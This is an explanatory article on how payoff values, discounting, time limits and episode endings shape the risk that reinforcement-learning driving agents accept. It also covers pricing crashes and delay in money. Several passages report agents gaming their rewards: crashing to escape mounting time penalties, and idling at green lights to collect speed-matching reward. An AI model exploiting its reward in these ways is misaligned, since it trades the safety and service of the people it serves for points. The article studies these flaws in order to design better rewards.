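# Choosing reward values for self-driving cars and other high-stakes learning agents

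## What payoffs are and how they steer a learning driver

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts shifts towards whatever behaviour collects the most reward. In chess or Go, the reward can follow from the rules, which define a win. Driving has no equivalent rule. A car that stays in the driveway never hits anyone, but every trip carries some risk of a crash. Someone therefore has to decide how many points to deduct for a crash and how many for each minute of delay. These numbers are the payoffs. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems and of treatment advice for intensive care face the same task.

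Textbooks contain little guidance on choosing reward values. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers set these values for self-driving cars. They note that even a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises, yet Sutton and Barto's standard text on reinforcement learning spends just four paragraphs on designing a reward where no measure of success exists beforehand.

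### From one decision to a score for a whole way of driving

American engineers use the term "unprotected left turn" for a left turn across oncoming traffic at a junction with no green arrow to hold that traffic back.

The state is the situation at one instant: the car's position and speed, the distance and speed of each oncoming vehicle, the colour of the light. An action is what the car does next, such as holding the brake or pulling out. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) use a simulator they adapted for the streets of Tartu, Estonia, in which the agent picks one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering angles every tenth of a second. The policy is the learned rule that gives each action a probability in each state. For instance, it might give "pull out" a probability of 0.9 when the nearest oncoming car is far away. A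 trajectory is one complete drive, written as a sequence of states and actions.

The reward function gives the agent a number at every time step, based on the state, the action and the state that follows. It might give −1 for each second on the road and −1,000 for a second in which the car crashes. The return is the sum of these numbers over one drive, so a 60-second drive without a crash has a return of −60. Many designers apply a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. At 0.99 per second, a crash eight seconds from now counts about 92 percent as much as a crash now.

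No single return says how good a policy is, because a reckless driver can be lucky. What counts is the expected return, the average over all the drives that the policy might produce. Knox and colleagues write it, without a discount, as

J(π) = E[ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … + R(s_T−1, a_T−1, s_T) ]

Here π is the policy, s and a are states and actions, R is the reward function, T is the number of states in the drive, and E is the average over possible starting points and all chance events during the drive. A policy that pulls out at once, finishes in 60 seconds, and crashes once in a thousand drives has an expected return of −60 − 1,000/1,000, or −61. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over many simulated drives is an unbiased estimate of it.

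Learning algorithms roughly alternate between two steps. They estimate J for the current policy from experience, and then they change the policy so that the estimate goes up. The danger of a crash enters this loop only through the reward numbers. (Control engineers usually flip the sign, speak of costs, and minimise them. The problem is the same.)

### The left turn with numbers

Let the car at the junction have two choices. It can go now, with some probability p of a crash. Or it can wait 8 seconds for a gap that is certainly safe. Waiting costs 1 point a second and a crash costs 1,000. Everything else about the drive is the same either way, so only these terms matter:

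- going now has an expected payoff of −1,000 × p;
- waiting has a payoff of −8.

Going is the better choice whenever 1,000 × p is less than 8, which means whenever the crash probability p is below 1 in 125. An agent that has learned the best policy for these payoffs pulls out at any gap where the risk is lower than that. A human driver who accepted a 1-in-125 chance of a collision at each left turn would soon lose their licence, but the agent has learned correctly from the two payoffs it was given.

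If the crash payoff is changed to −10 million and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold drops to 8 in 10 million, or 1 in 1.25 million. At a gap with a crash probability of 1 in 10,000, the first agent goes and the second waits, even if both have the same sensors, learning algorithm and training.

In general, the agent goes when p is less than the penalty for waiting divided by the penalty for crashing. The payoffs affect this choice only through their ratio, as a few more pairs show for the same 8-second wait.

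| Payoff per second of waiting | Payoff for a crash | The agent goes when the crash probability is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −10,000,000 | 1 in 1,250,000 |
| −1 | −1,000 | 1 in 125 |
| −1,000 | −1,000,000 | 1 in 125 |
| −1 | −10 | 4 in 5 |
| −1 | −5 | any value, including a certain crash |

In the third row, raising the collision penalty from a thousand to a million does not make the driver more cautious, because the penalty for each second has gone up by the same factor. This is why Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, call a hand-set collision penalty hard to interpret by itself. Its meaning depends on the size of all the other rewards and penalties.

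The seemingly silly result in the last row can also occur with a much larger crash penalty if the wait is longer. If a car stands behind a stationary obstacle at −1 a second, then after 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes, its accumulated penalty equals that of a crash at −1,000. Abouelazm and colleagues describe this case, taken from Knox and colleagues, in which the agent may drive into the obstacle because the accumulated penalty for standing still exceeds the collision penalty.

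By the same arithmetic, the agent accepts more risk per turn as the queue of oncoming cars gets longer, even though its payoffs are fixed. If the next safe gap is 60 seconds away, the agent with the 1,000-point crash accepts any crash probability below 60 in 1,000, about 1 in 17. On a real road, waiting also carries risk, because another car may hit the one waiting at the junction. If that happens with probability q, the agent compares p − q with the same threshold.

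The effect also appears in published driving agents. In the Tartu simulator, Sisask and colleagues give an agent 0.25 for every waypoint it reaches, with waypoints about five seconds apart. The reward for hitting another vehicle is −C × (1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. At 10 metres per second and C = 1, the penalty is 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of free driving. At C = 0.1 it is 0.2 points, less than the reward for one waypoint. For agents with C of at least 0.5, a collision also ends the drive, so they lose all later rewards. The network receives the agent's C as an input, so a single policy learns to drive under the whole range of values. They report that some of the resulting drivers avoid collisions at all costs and others largely ignore them.

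The method comes from Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) used the simulator to train cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians together. Lowering the number that governs sensitivity to red lights made the trained policy more likely to run them, without retraining. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to make "aggressive", "normal" and "cautious" drivers from one trained network. The three differ only in ten reward weights, which multiply each measured aspect of a drive before the reward function adds the results.

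### Rescaling the rewards, and adding a constant

Two rules about reward numbers follow directly from the sum.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. If the number is k, every policy's expected return is multiplied by k, so their ranking stays the same. For example, the best policy is the same whether payoffs are in dollars or cents. However, a particular algorithm may find that policy faster at some scales than at others.

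Adding a constant c to the reward at every time step can change how policies rank. It changes the return of an N-step drive by c × N. If all drives have the same number of steps, every policy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. But the length of a drive depends partly on the policy, so a positive constant favours policies that take longer, and a negative one favours policies that finish sooner.

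In the junction example, suppose the whole drive takes 60 seconds if the car goes at once and 68 if it waits. Ignoring crashes, the returns are −60 and −68. How do they change if a designer adds a constant to the reward for each second?

- With +1, both returns are 0. Time is now free, and the agent waits whenever going carries any risk at all.
- With +2, the returns are +60 and +68. Now the agent earns points by waiting, so it waits on an empty road too, and its best plan is to sit at the junction for as long as the simulation lets it.
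- With −9, the returns are −600 and −680. The wait costs 80 points, and if a crash leaves the length of the drive unchanged, the agent pulls out at any crash probability below 80 in 1,000, or 1 in 12.5.

Nobody changed the collision penalty in any of the three cases. Even a small bonus for every step without a crash, or a small penalty for every step, changes how much an extra second is worth to the agent, and so how much risk it will take to save one. The size of the effect also depends on when a drive ends, because a crash that ends the drive also ends the per-step penalty.

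### Where driving systems use reinforcement learning now

Developers in 2025 and 2026 describe two main uses. One is self-play, in which the agent learns among copies of itself in a simulator. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic gets more competent as the policy improves, so the problems get harder without anyone designing them. Gigaflow is the largest demonstration. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The agents never see human driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy beat the previous best on three driving benchmarks, and that it went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents when payoffs were set to put safety first for every car. It also learned unprotected left turns. In one test with closed roads, early versions managed only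 the right turn, and it took a trillion simulation steps for all the agents to succeed reliably.

The Gigaflow team acknowledges that these results come only from simulation. Their agents are given the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles and don't have to work them out from camera images. Sisask and colleagues want to put a policy of this kind on a real car in Tartu but have not yet done so. On one standard set of simulated routes, their two models had driving scores of 29 and 30, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

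*SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to real-world use, because a policy that maximises its reward may be unpredictable to the humans around it. Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play policy in 1,000 difficult traffic scenes. It scored about 60 out of 100 among cars that ran on the same kind of policy and about 39 among replays of recorded human drivers. Part of that gap must come from the replays, which do not react to the car. But the score also fell to 47 among simple rule-based cars that do react, and the team concludes that the policy had overfitted to its training partners. Several groups now combine self-play with human data. *SPACeR* ties self-play to a model of human driving, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds a small amount of human data to self-play.

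The other use is fine-tuning, in which reinforcement learning adjusts a planner that has already learned to imitate recorded human driving. The chipmaker NVIDIA says in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* that it finished training its open driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, with reinforcement learning. It also offers a tool, AlpaGym, that runs a driving model in a simulator where the model's braking and steering change what happens next. Developers who use AlpaGym choose the payoffs themselves by defining reward functions from the simulator's measurements. *CLEAR* (2026) keeps the imitation-trained model's plan and learns only corrections to it.

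Fine-tuning can visibly change how a car drives. *Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a planner that tended to stay behind slow vehicles, with examples of assertive driving from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Afterwards the planner moved left and overtook. Ordinary supervised training on the same examples also made the planner more aggressive, so reinforcement learning was not the only way to produce that change.

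Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also uses reinforcement learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a training loop in which the driving software gains experience in simulation and receives "rewards or penalties based on its actions". The document gives no amounts, so an outsider cannot repeat the left-turn calculation for a Waymo car. In *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, Waymo researchers Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) also used reinforcement learning to improve models of other road users, which are used for simulation and for predicting what traffic will do.

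NVIDIA says that most training recipes for autonomous vehicles compare a model's output with recorded driving, without showing the model the consequences of its choices. Trial and error on real roads is even rarer, although *DriveDPO* (2025) mentions one earlier research system that ran reinforcement learning on a vehicle to follow a lane. Waymo says its software flags poor driving from real trips, generates better alternatives as training data, and tests the result in simulation before a new version goes out to the cars.

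The learned planner does not have final control in those cars either. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law and acts as a hard backstop (it uses reinforcement learning techniques, among others). A threshold such as 1 in 125 therefore describes an agent that learned from its payoffs alone. In a car that began by imitating people and has a checker, the payoffs influence the driving, but the crash risk the car finally accepts also depends on the imitation and the checker.

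## Listing the outcomes to value and fixing when a drive ends

Designers have to decide which outcomes matter before they can weigh them against each other, such as a crash against a minute's delay. Knox and colleagues list eight kinds of outcome for a drive: progress to the destination, time spent driving, collisions, obeying the law, fuel consumption, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. The last kind includes effects on people in other cars, pedestrians, cyclists, the public body that maintains the roads, and the climate. An outcome becomes an attribute of the reward function once the designer finds a way to measure it, such as litres of fuel or seconds of delay.

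The list of people and groups with a stake in the drive is just as long, and includes passengers, taxi and ride-sharing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, residents along the route, and society as a whole. Their interests conflict, and how much each should count varies between manufacturers, between regions and even between two trips by the same car. Knox and colleagues see two ways to handle this. A designer can write many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

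*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) switches between three rewards, depending on whether the passenger has asked for a fast ride, a comfortable ride or an emergency stop. Its fast-driving reward still includes traffic rules, the speed limit and a collision penalty that outweighs everything else, because fast driving puts other people at risk as well as the passenger.

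### Reward the outcome, not the way of driving

Sutton and Barto's textbook and Russell and Norvig's standard text on artificial intelligence give nearly the same advice about what to put in the reward. Knox and colleagues shorten it to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". Of the 19 publications on driving agents in their survey, 13 clearly went against this advice by rewarding or penalising some way of driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane, steering straight, or not changing lanes.

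These are usually good habits, but they can be bad ones. For example, a careful driver moves over a lane if a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably at the kerb, but an agent with a lane-change penalty loses reward for doing so.

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) report a stranger case from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They trained an agent with the reward function from Roach, an earlier driving planner. It rewards the car at every step for matching a "desired speed" set by hand-written rules, and at a red light the desired speed is zero. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly. Some agents learned to stay put when the light turned green, because it would soon turn red again and they could collect more easy reward. In many training runs the agents later stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

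The same objection could apply to a real outcome such as fuel use, since a fuel penalty might discourage the car from accelerating out of danger. Knox and colleagues answer that a correctly weighted fuel penalty would be tiny next to the collision penalty, so it would hardly affect how often the car crashes. Giving up a little of one real outcome for more of another can also improve the drive as a whole, whereas nobody gains when the agent trades safety for a more central position in the lane. One way to sort candidate attributes is to ask whether anyone would still care about the attribute if everything else about the drive stayed the same. Passengers would care about a smooth ride, but hardly anyone would care about the steering angle.

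Hints about good driving don't belong on the list of outcomes, although designers often add them to the reward because they can speed up learning (this is called reward shaping).

### Outcomes left out, and outcomes counted twice

Leaving an outcome out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. If the reward includes only progress, time and collisions, two drives that take equally long and end safely have the same return, even if one of them threw the passengers against their seat belts at every junction. If harsh braking saves a tenth of a second, the agent prefers the harsh drive.

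Knox and colleagues judged that all ten of the reward functions they studied most closely lack at least one of the eight attributes. They call this judgement highly subjective because nobody has defined the attributes mathematically. For instance, a penalty on acceleration might count as partly covering both fuel use and passenger experience. Abouelazm and colleagues found similar gaps in their review. Nine publications omitted comfort, and the reward functions consistently left out fuel and other costs.

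Recent work still has these gaps. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one of their driving agents with a simple reward that has terms for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. Comfort, lane position and elapsed time all have a coefficient of zero. Their more complex reward includes these three, but neither reward has a term for fuel or wear.

Some reward functions include an attribute but measure it too coarsely. In the review by Abouelazm and colleagues, the most common safety term is a fixed penalty for any collision, which penalizes a bump at walking pace as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed. This reward gives an agent no reason to brake once a collision has become unavoidable.

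Double counting is the opposite mistake. Suppose a designer penalises both collisions and repair costs. A crash that dents the car incurs both penalties, so the dent counts twice. Deleting either penalty would leave something out, because only the collision penalty covers injured people and other people's property, and only the repair penalty covers ordinary wear from rough driving. Knox and colleagues suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car. The designer can then drop the penalty for damage to the car, since repair costs already include it.

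Duplicates can be hard to spot. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) has one reward for distance covered along the lane since the last step and another for current speed, as a fraction of 80 km/h. When the car is following its lane, both measure the same thing, because speed is distance per step. At 80 km/h the car collects four times as much speed reward per step as at 20 km/h, but it finishes the route in a quarter of the steps, so without a discount the total is the same. Raising the speed reward to make the car hurry therefore only makes distance worth more compared with a crash. The designer needs a discount or a time limit to make the car hurry.

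### Three outcomes that are hard to measure

**Progress** can be measured as the share of the route that the car completes in each step, which adds up to 1 over a whole trip. Knox and colleagues show the flaw in this measure with two policies that get the same average score. A policy that always stops exactly halfway scores 0.5 on every trip. A policy that completes half its trips and never sets off on the rest also averages 0.5 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0). But they would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always abandons them halfway.

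A bonus of 1 for arriving would separate the two policies, since the second would then average 1.0 and the first would still score 0.5. However, a car would lose the whole bonus whether it stopped 50 metres or 5 kilometres from the door. The value of a drop-off point depends on how useful it is to the passenger, and the car rarely knows enough to judge that. A passenger going to a pharmacy may need urgent medicine or may just want a snack. Knox and colleagues suggest letting passengers tell the car when arriving is especially important.

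CARLA's official driving score, which researchers use to rank finished systems, has a similar flaw. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that this can reward stopping early. For example, a car might commit one infraction per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, with each infraction multiplying its score by 0.7. If it stops after 3 kilometres, it scores 30 × 0.7³, or about 10.3. If it completes the route, it scores 100 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised version of the score on long routes for this reason.

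To value obeying the law, a designer could use the legal penalties for breaking it, but these include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and occasionally time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them. The penalties also leave out the harm to other people, and adding that harm risks counting a collision twice. Laws also vary by place. One publication in the survey by Knox and colleagues rewards the car for moving to the right-hand lane when that lane is free. Some US states require this of drivers who are not overtaking, so whether the reward measures an outcome or just encourages a habit depends on where the car is.

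A good driver should sometimes break a rule. Jaeger and colleagues allow for this by reducing the reward for progress while the car is, for example, speeding. The agent then normally keeps to the speed limit but can exceed it to avoid a collision. This avoids the problem of units, since the penalty for lawbreaking is a loss of progress reward, but someone still has to choose the size of the reduction.

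**Passenger experience.** A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes later than they would have, even if it had detected the obstacle all along, and collision counts don't include this. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an industry standard that rates comfort by how vibration affects the spine. But the rating depends on the passenger's age and height, and a taxi carries different passengers throughout the day and sometimes none. Penalties on acceleration and on jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) are easier to calculate, though a penalty on hard braking may conflict with safety.

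Knox and colleagues consider asking passengers to rate each ride. Ratings can be biased, however, and a survey after every trip would be a nuisance. Repeat bookings may be better evidence, but they come long after the drive and also reflect price and waiting times. Knox and colleagues are sure that passenger experience belongs on the list of outcomes and leave open exactly what to measure.

Adding litres, minutes and injuries together requires a common unit, such as money. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) objects to adding them at all, because a single total hides which objective should come first.

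### A crash can be the cheapest way to end a drive

The payoffs also depend on settings that look like technical details. One of them is the rule for when a drive ends.

The car stuck behind an obstacle could escape its mounting delay penalty by crashing. If a crash ends the drive, crashing can also reduce the total penalty on an open road. If the car loses 1 point per second and 500 points for a crash, then with 600 seconds left, finishing the trip scores −600 and crashing immediately scores −500.

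With less than 500 seconds to go, finishing scores better than crashing. A designer who tests the car only on five-minute routes would therefore never see the problem, which would appear on a ten-minute route. There are at least two remedies. The designer can make the collision penalty larger than the total delay penalty for the longest possible drive, or keep subtracting points after a crash for the time the trip would still have taken. With the second remedy, a crash on the ten-minute route loses 500 + 600 = 1,100 points, and crashing is always 500 points worse than finishing, whatever the length of the route.

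When rewards are positive, ending the drive punishes the agent. In the reward that Jaeger and colleagues designed, the car can earn 100 points, one for each percent of the route. A collision ends the drive and subtracts 1 point. They keep this penalty small so that, early in training, the agent is not punished for starting to drive. But the car also forfeits the points for the rest of the route, so without a discount its total loss depends on where it collides. A car that would otherwise have finished cleanly loses 101 points if it collides at the start of the route, and 11 if it collides after 90 percent of it. The agent has much less to lose near its destination, although a collision there can injure a pedestrian just as easily.

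*Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a collision penalty with the opposite slope. The penalty is half of what the car has earned so far, up to a maximum of 20 points. A car that has earned nothing therefore isn't penalized for a collision, and the full penalty applies only once it has earned 40 points.

Other events can end a drive. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) subtracts 500 points for a collision and adds 200 for reaching the goal. After a grace period, it also ends the drive if the car spends 1 second off the road, 3 seconds in the wrong lane, or 10 seconds below a minimum speed. The low-speed rule saves training time by ending drives in which the car doesn't move. But unless the simulator makes an exception, the rule also ends the drive of a car that waits 15 seconds for a safe gap, and that car can no longer earn the 200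 points. One of the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined makes an exception for cars stopped behind an obstacle or at a red light.

### Time limits

Simulated drives usually have a time limit, which affects the total penalty for staying put. Another of the ten reward functions deducts 0.01 points for every step of 0.2 seconds. With its 20-second limit, a car that never moves loses 1 point. With the 60-second limit that the same researchers used for junctions with blocked views, it loses 3 points, while the penalty for a collision stays at 10. A third reward function deducts 50 points for either running out of time or colliding.

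A deadline can also make an agent reckless. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car stuck in a slow queue, nine places from its exit. At each step the car can stay in the queue or try to overtake. Staying moves it forward one place half the time. Trying to overtake moves it forward 80 percent of the time but has a 10 percent chance of causing a collision that ends the drive. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the exit.

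The car's best action depends on how much time is left, even if nothing about the collision changes. With unlimited time and no discount, the car should never overtake, because queueing will eventually get it to the exit. If it is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, because overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and queueing with probability 0.5. With two steps left, it should queue first and overtake only if that fails, which gives a success probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. Overtaking first gives 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88, if 10 percent of attempts leave the car where it was.

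How to treat a time limit depends on why it is there. If the deadline is real, Pardo and colleagues recommend including the remaining time in the agent's input. Without that information, two situations that differ only in the time left look identical to the agent, and it can only learn a fixed mix of queueing and overtaking for each place in the queue.

If the time limit exists only to keep training drives short, the agent should learn as though the drive continued. Many algorithms estimate the return still to come from each state, called the state's value. After a real ending, such as a crash, that future return is zero. When time runs out, the algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state instead. Pardo and colleagues tested this on a simulated one-legged robot. When the robot learned to cover as much ground as possible in a fixed time, it threw itself forward at the end and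 fell. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, from training runs of only 200, when the algorithm added the estimated value at the cut-off.

The world doesn't stop at a set point in a taxi's trip, so treating a timeout as an interruption usually suits driving. *Generative Planning for Temporally Coordinated Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* does this for a 1-kilometre route with a 200-second limit. Knox and colleagues suspect that most of the time limits in the ten papers they reviewed also exist only for training, and that the researchers handled them correctly, but they rarely had the information to check.

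### Step length and discounting

A discount factor of 0.99 sounds close to 1, but the agent applies it at every step, and a step is often a tenth of a second. An accident 10 seconds ahead is then 100 steps away and counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, of its penalty. One that is 60 seconds ahead counts for 0.24 percent. Knox and colleagues report step lengths from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and discount factors of 0.9, 0.99 and 1. These combinations all come from their ten papers:

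| Step length | Discount per step | Weight of an accident 10 seconds ahead | Weight of an accident 60 seconds ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 0.99 | 95% | 74% |
| 0.4 s | 0.99 | 78% | 22% |
| 0.1 s | 0.99 | 37% | 0.24% |
| 0.033 s | 0.99 | 5% | almost nothing |
| 0.1 s | 0.9 | 0.003% | almost nothing |
| 0.1 s | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The discount matters most when a car gains something now and runs the risk later. With a discount of 0.99 per step of a tenth of a second, the agent will accept up to 2.7 times as much risk as it would without discounting for a manoeuvre that saves a second now but may cause a crash 10 seconds later. If the crash would come a minute later, it will accept more than 400 times as much. The effect is small for decisions such as when to brake, because the danger is only a second or two away. For a penalty a minute ahead to keep 90 percent of its value, the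 discount would have to be about 0.9998 per step.

Discounting also shrinks the penalty for delay, sometimes enough to reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the car is again 600 seconds from its destination, with the same −1 per second and −500 for a crash. If each step is a tenth of a second, the car loses 0.1 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, even an endless series of these losses adds up to only 0.1 ÷ 0.01, or 10 points. The car now loses about 10 points by finishing and 500 by crashing, so it drives on. But the penalty for a ten-minute delay is now hardly larger than for a one-minute delay.

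Knox and colleagues leave the discount out when they calculate returns, because drives end and the standard view is that tasks that end need no discount. Researchers use one anyway because it helps deep reinforcement learning work. The agent then optimises the discounted sum, so a designer who checks only the undiscounted payoffs is checking a different task from the one the agent is learning.

Step length also changes the relative size of penalties, because some apply once and others at every step. One of the ten reward functions deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian, and 100 points for every tenth of a second in which the car overlaps the opposite lane. One second across the centre line therefore loses the car 1,000 points, ten times the collision penalty. A collision also ends the drive, so the car loses the rewards that would have followed as well as the 100 points. Neither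 effect is apparent from the two figures of −100. Doubling the step length would halve the total penalty for that second in the wrong lane and leave the collision penalty unchanged.

A reader therefore needs the reward function, the discount factor, the ending rules and the step length to work out what an agent is being rewarded for. Only one of the ten papers gave all four in full. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the rest, and the researchers did not always know. One paper's first author could not say how many simulated seconds a step lasted, and the original CARLA paper's first author only suspected that the discount factor was 0.99.

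## Putting a value on accidents and on lost time

To add up litres of fuel, minutes and injuries, most designers give each attribute a weight and adjust the weights until the car drives acceptably. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money instead. The return of a drive would then be the change it causes in expected net profit, summed over everyone affected, including people outside the car. The attributes would need no weights, because a dollar of fuel and a dollar of injury would count the same.

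Rewards measured in money are common where profit is the goal, as in stock trading, but Knox and colleagues knew of no driving agent trained with them. They were surprised at how many outcomes of a drive can be priced. Some prices come directly from the market. For example, Caltrans (2026), California's transportation department, puts the running costs of a car, excluding fuel, at about 41 cents a mile. For outcomes that nobody sells, such as a smaller chance of dying, Knox and colleagues propose finding out what people are willing to pay.

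Because the sum covers everyone, payments between the people affected cancel out. A $200 speeding fine costs the operator $200 and brings the city $200, so it doesn't change the total. The total still includes the harm that speeding does to other people.

Expressing outcomes in money removes the need to choose weights, but somebody still has to set the prices. In November 2024, grant guidance from the US Department of Transportation, USDOT (2024), still provided for putting a dollar value on carbon dioxide. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) says the department removed its values in May 2025 and cites an executive order as a reason for no longer recommending them. Caltrans lists $48 a ton for California and zero for the federal government. A reward function built on federal prices would have lost its climate term when the values were removed, even though the cars' emissions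 had not changed.

### The value of a statistical life

The monetary value assigned to a death matters far more than the price of fuel. Governments have needed such a value for decades, for example to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. They use the value of a statistical life, which USDOT's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death.

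Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, and each would pay $142 to remove it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent an average of one death, without knowing whose. That total is the value of a statistical life in this group. In general, the value is the payment divided by the reduction in risk, here $142 ÷ 0.00001.

USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), whose current version took effect in March 2026, gives the latest American figure, $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and $11.6 million for 2020, the value Knox and colleagues cited. The increase comes from inflation and higher real incomes. The method has stayed the same since 2013, so the rise is not evidence that Americans have become more careful.

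Economists estimate the value mainly from wages or surveys. If two jobs are identical except that one pays $1,420 more a year and carries an extra 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, the people who take the riskier job are accepting $14.2 million per expected death. The American figure is based on wage studies of this kind. Surveys ask people what they would pay for a safer road or product. Britain's transport department relies on surveys and uses roughly £2 million, about a fifth of the American figure. Higher American incomes explain some of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the difference in method.

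Both methods have weaknesses. Workers may not know how dangerous a job is, or may have no other offer, and few people can say what a change in risk from 3 to 2 in 100,000 is worth to them. People's choices about risk are also inconsistent. In the Allais paradox, people choose between gambles in ways that no single set of values can explain. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, uses the paradox to argue against training cars on people's moral intuitions, but it is equally a problem for inferring the value of a life from people's choices.

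### Injuries and whole crashes

Most crashes kill nobody, so a designer also needs values for injuries. USDOT uses a medical scale with six levels, the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale, and values each level as a fraction of a statistical life. With $14.2 million for a life, the values are:

| Worst injury | Fraction of a statistical life | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | 0.003 | $43,000 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 |
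| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Not survivable | 1 | $14.2 million |

Police reports seldom use this scale. Officers at the scene instead record a letter, from K for killed through A, B and C for lesser injuries to O for none. They can be wrong, since someone with a "possible injury" may turn out to be unhurt or to have internal bleeding. USDOT therefore converts each letter into probabilities over the medical levels and takes the average value, weighted by those probabilities.

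Simulated crashes need the same kind of conversion, because a simulator computes the speed of an impact, not the injury. If an impact has a 60 percent chance of causing a pedestrian a minor injury, a 10 percent chance of causing a serious one, and a 2 percent chance of causing death (invented figures), the penalty is 0.6 × $42,600 + 0.1 × $1,491,000 + 0.02 × $14,200,000, or about $459,000. The chance of death accounts for more than 60 percent of that. Serious injury and death are less likely in a slower impact, so the agent can reduce this penalty, unlike a fixed one, by braking before an unavoidable collision.

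USDOT also publishes average values for whole crashes, for analysts who know only how many crashes happened. A fatal crash has a higher value than a single death because the average includes every death and injury in such crashes. The value for a crash with only property damage reflects the average number of vehicles involved.

Repair and hospital bills are a small part of these values. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated the direct economic cost of American crashes in 2019 at $340 billion, and the total at nearly $1.4 trillion including lost life and quality of life. A designer who counted only the direct cost would leave out about three quarters of the harm.

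### The value of travel time

Analysts usually price a delay as a share of what people earn. USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* describes a percentage of hourly income that varies with the trip's purpose, means of transport and distance. California's figure for car travel, $16.45 an hour in 2021 dollars, is almost exactly half of the state's average hourly wage of $32.94. Caltrans lists the federal values for 2026 as $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 for travel between cities, both in 2024 dollars.

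These values are per person. USDOT assumes an average of 1.52 people in a car, so an hour of delay to the average car costs $33.14. A robotaxi on its way to a pick-up is empty, but somebody is waiting for it, and waiting time counts double under the federal guidance. An hour of delay to that empty car therefore costs $43.60, more than if it had one passenger.

The official values of travel time may be too high for driverless cars. They are based on car travel in which most people are driving, and someone who can sleep or work on the way may be willing to give up less to arrive sooner. If a passenger's time in the car is worth half as much, the car should take half as much risk to save the same amount of time.

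**Lateness.** The official method values every minute equally, so delaying 60 people by a minute is as bad as delaying one person by an hour. This is often wrong for an individual trip. A delay matters far more on the way to get urgent medicine than on the way to get a snack, and the harm can also jump at a particular moment. Suppose a passenger has to catch a train and the next one leaves an hour later. It makes little difference whether they arrive five minutes early or one minute early, but if they arrive a minute late, they wait an hour on the platform. At the waiting rate, that hour costs $43.60, which is 120 times the value of an ordinary minute in the car. A reward function can deduct this amount if the passenger hasn't arrived when the train leaves, but the agent then needs the departure time as an input.

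**Delay to other people.** A car that waits at a junction may hold up everyone behind it. USDOT treats congestion as an external cost, one that travellers impose on others and are unlikely to consider when they decide how to travel. A reward summed over everyone has to include this cost. If ten cars are queuing behind a self-driving car and all eleven carry the same number of people, each second of waiting costs eleven times as much as it would on an empty road.

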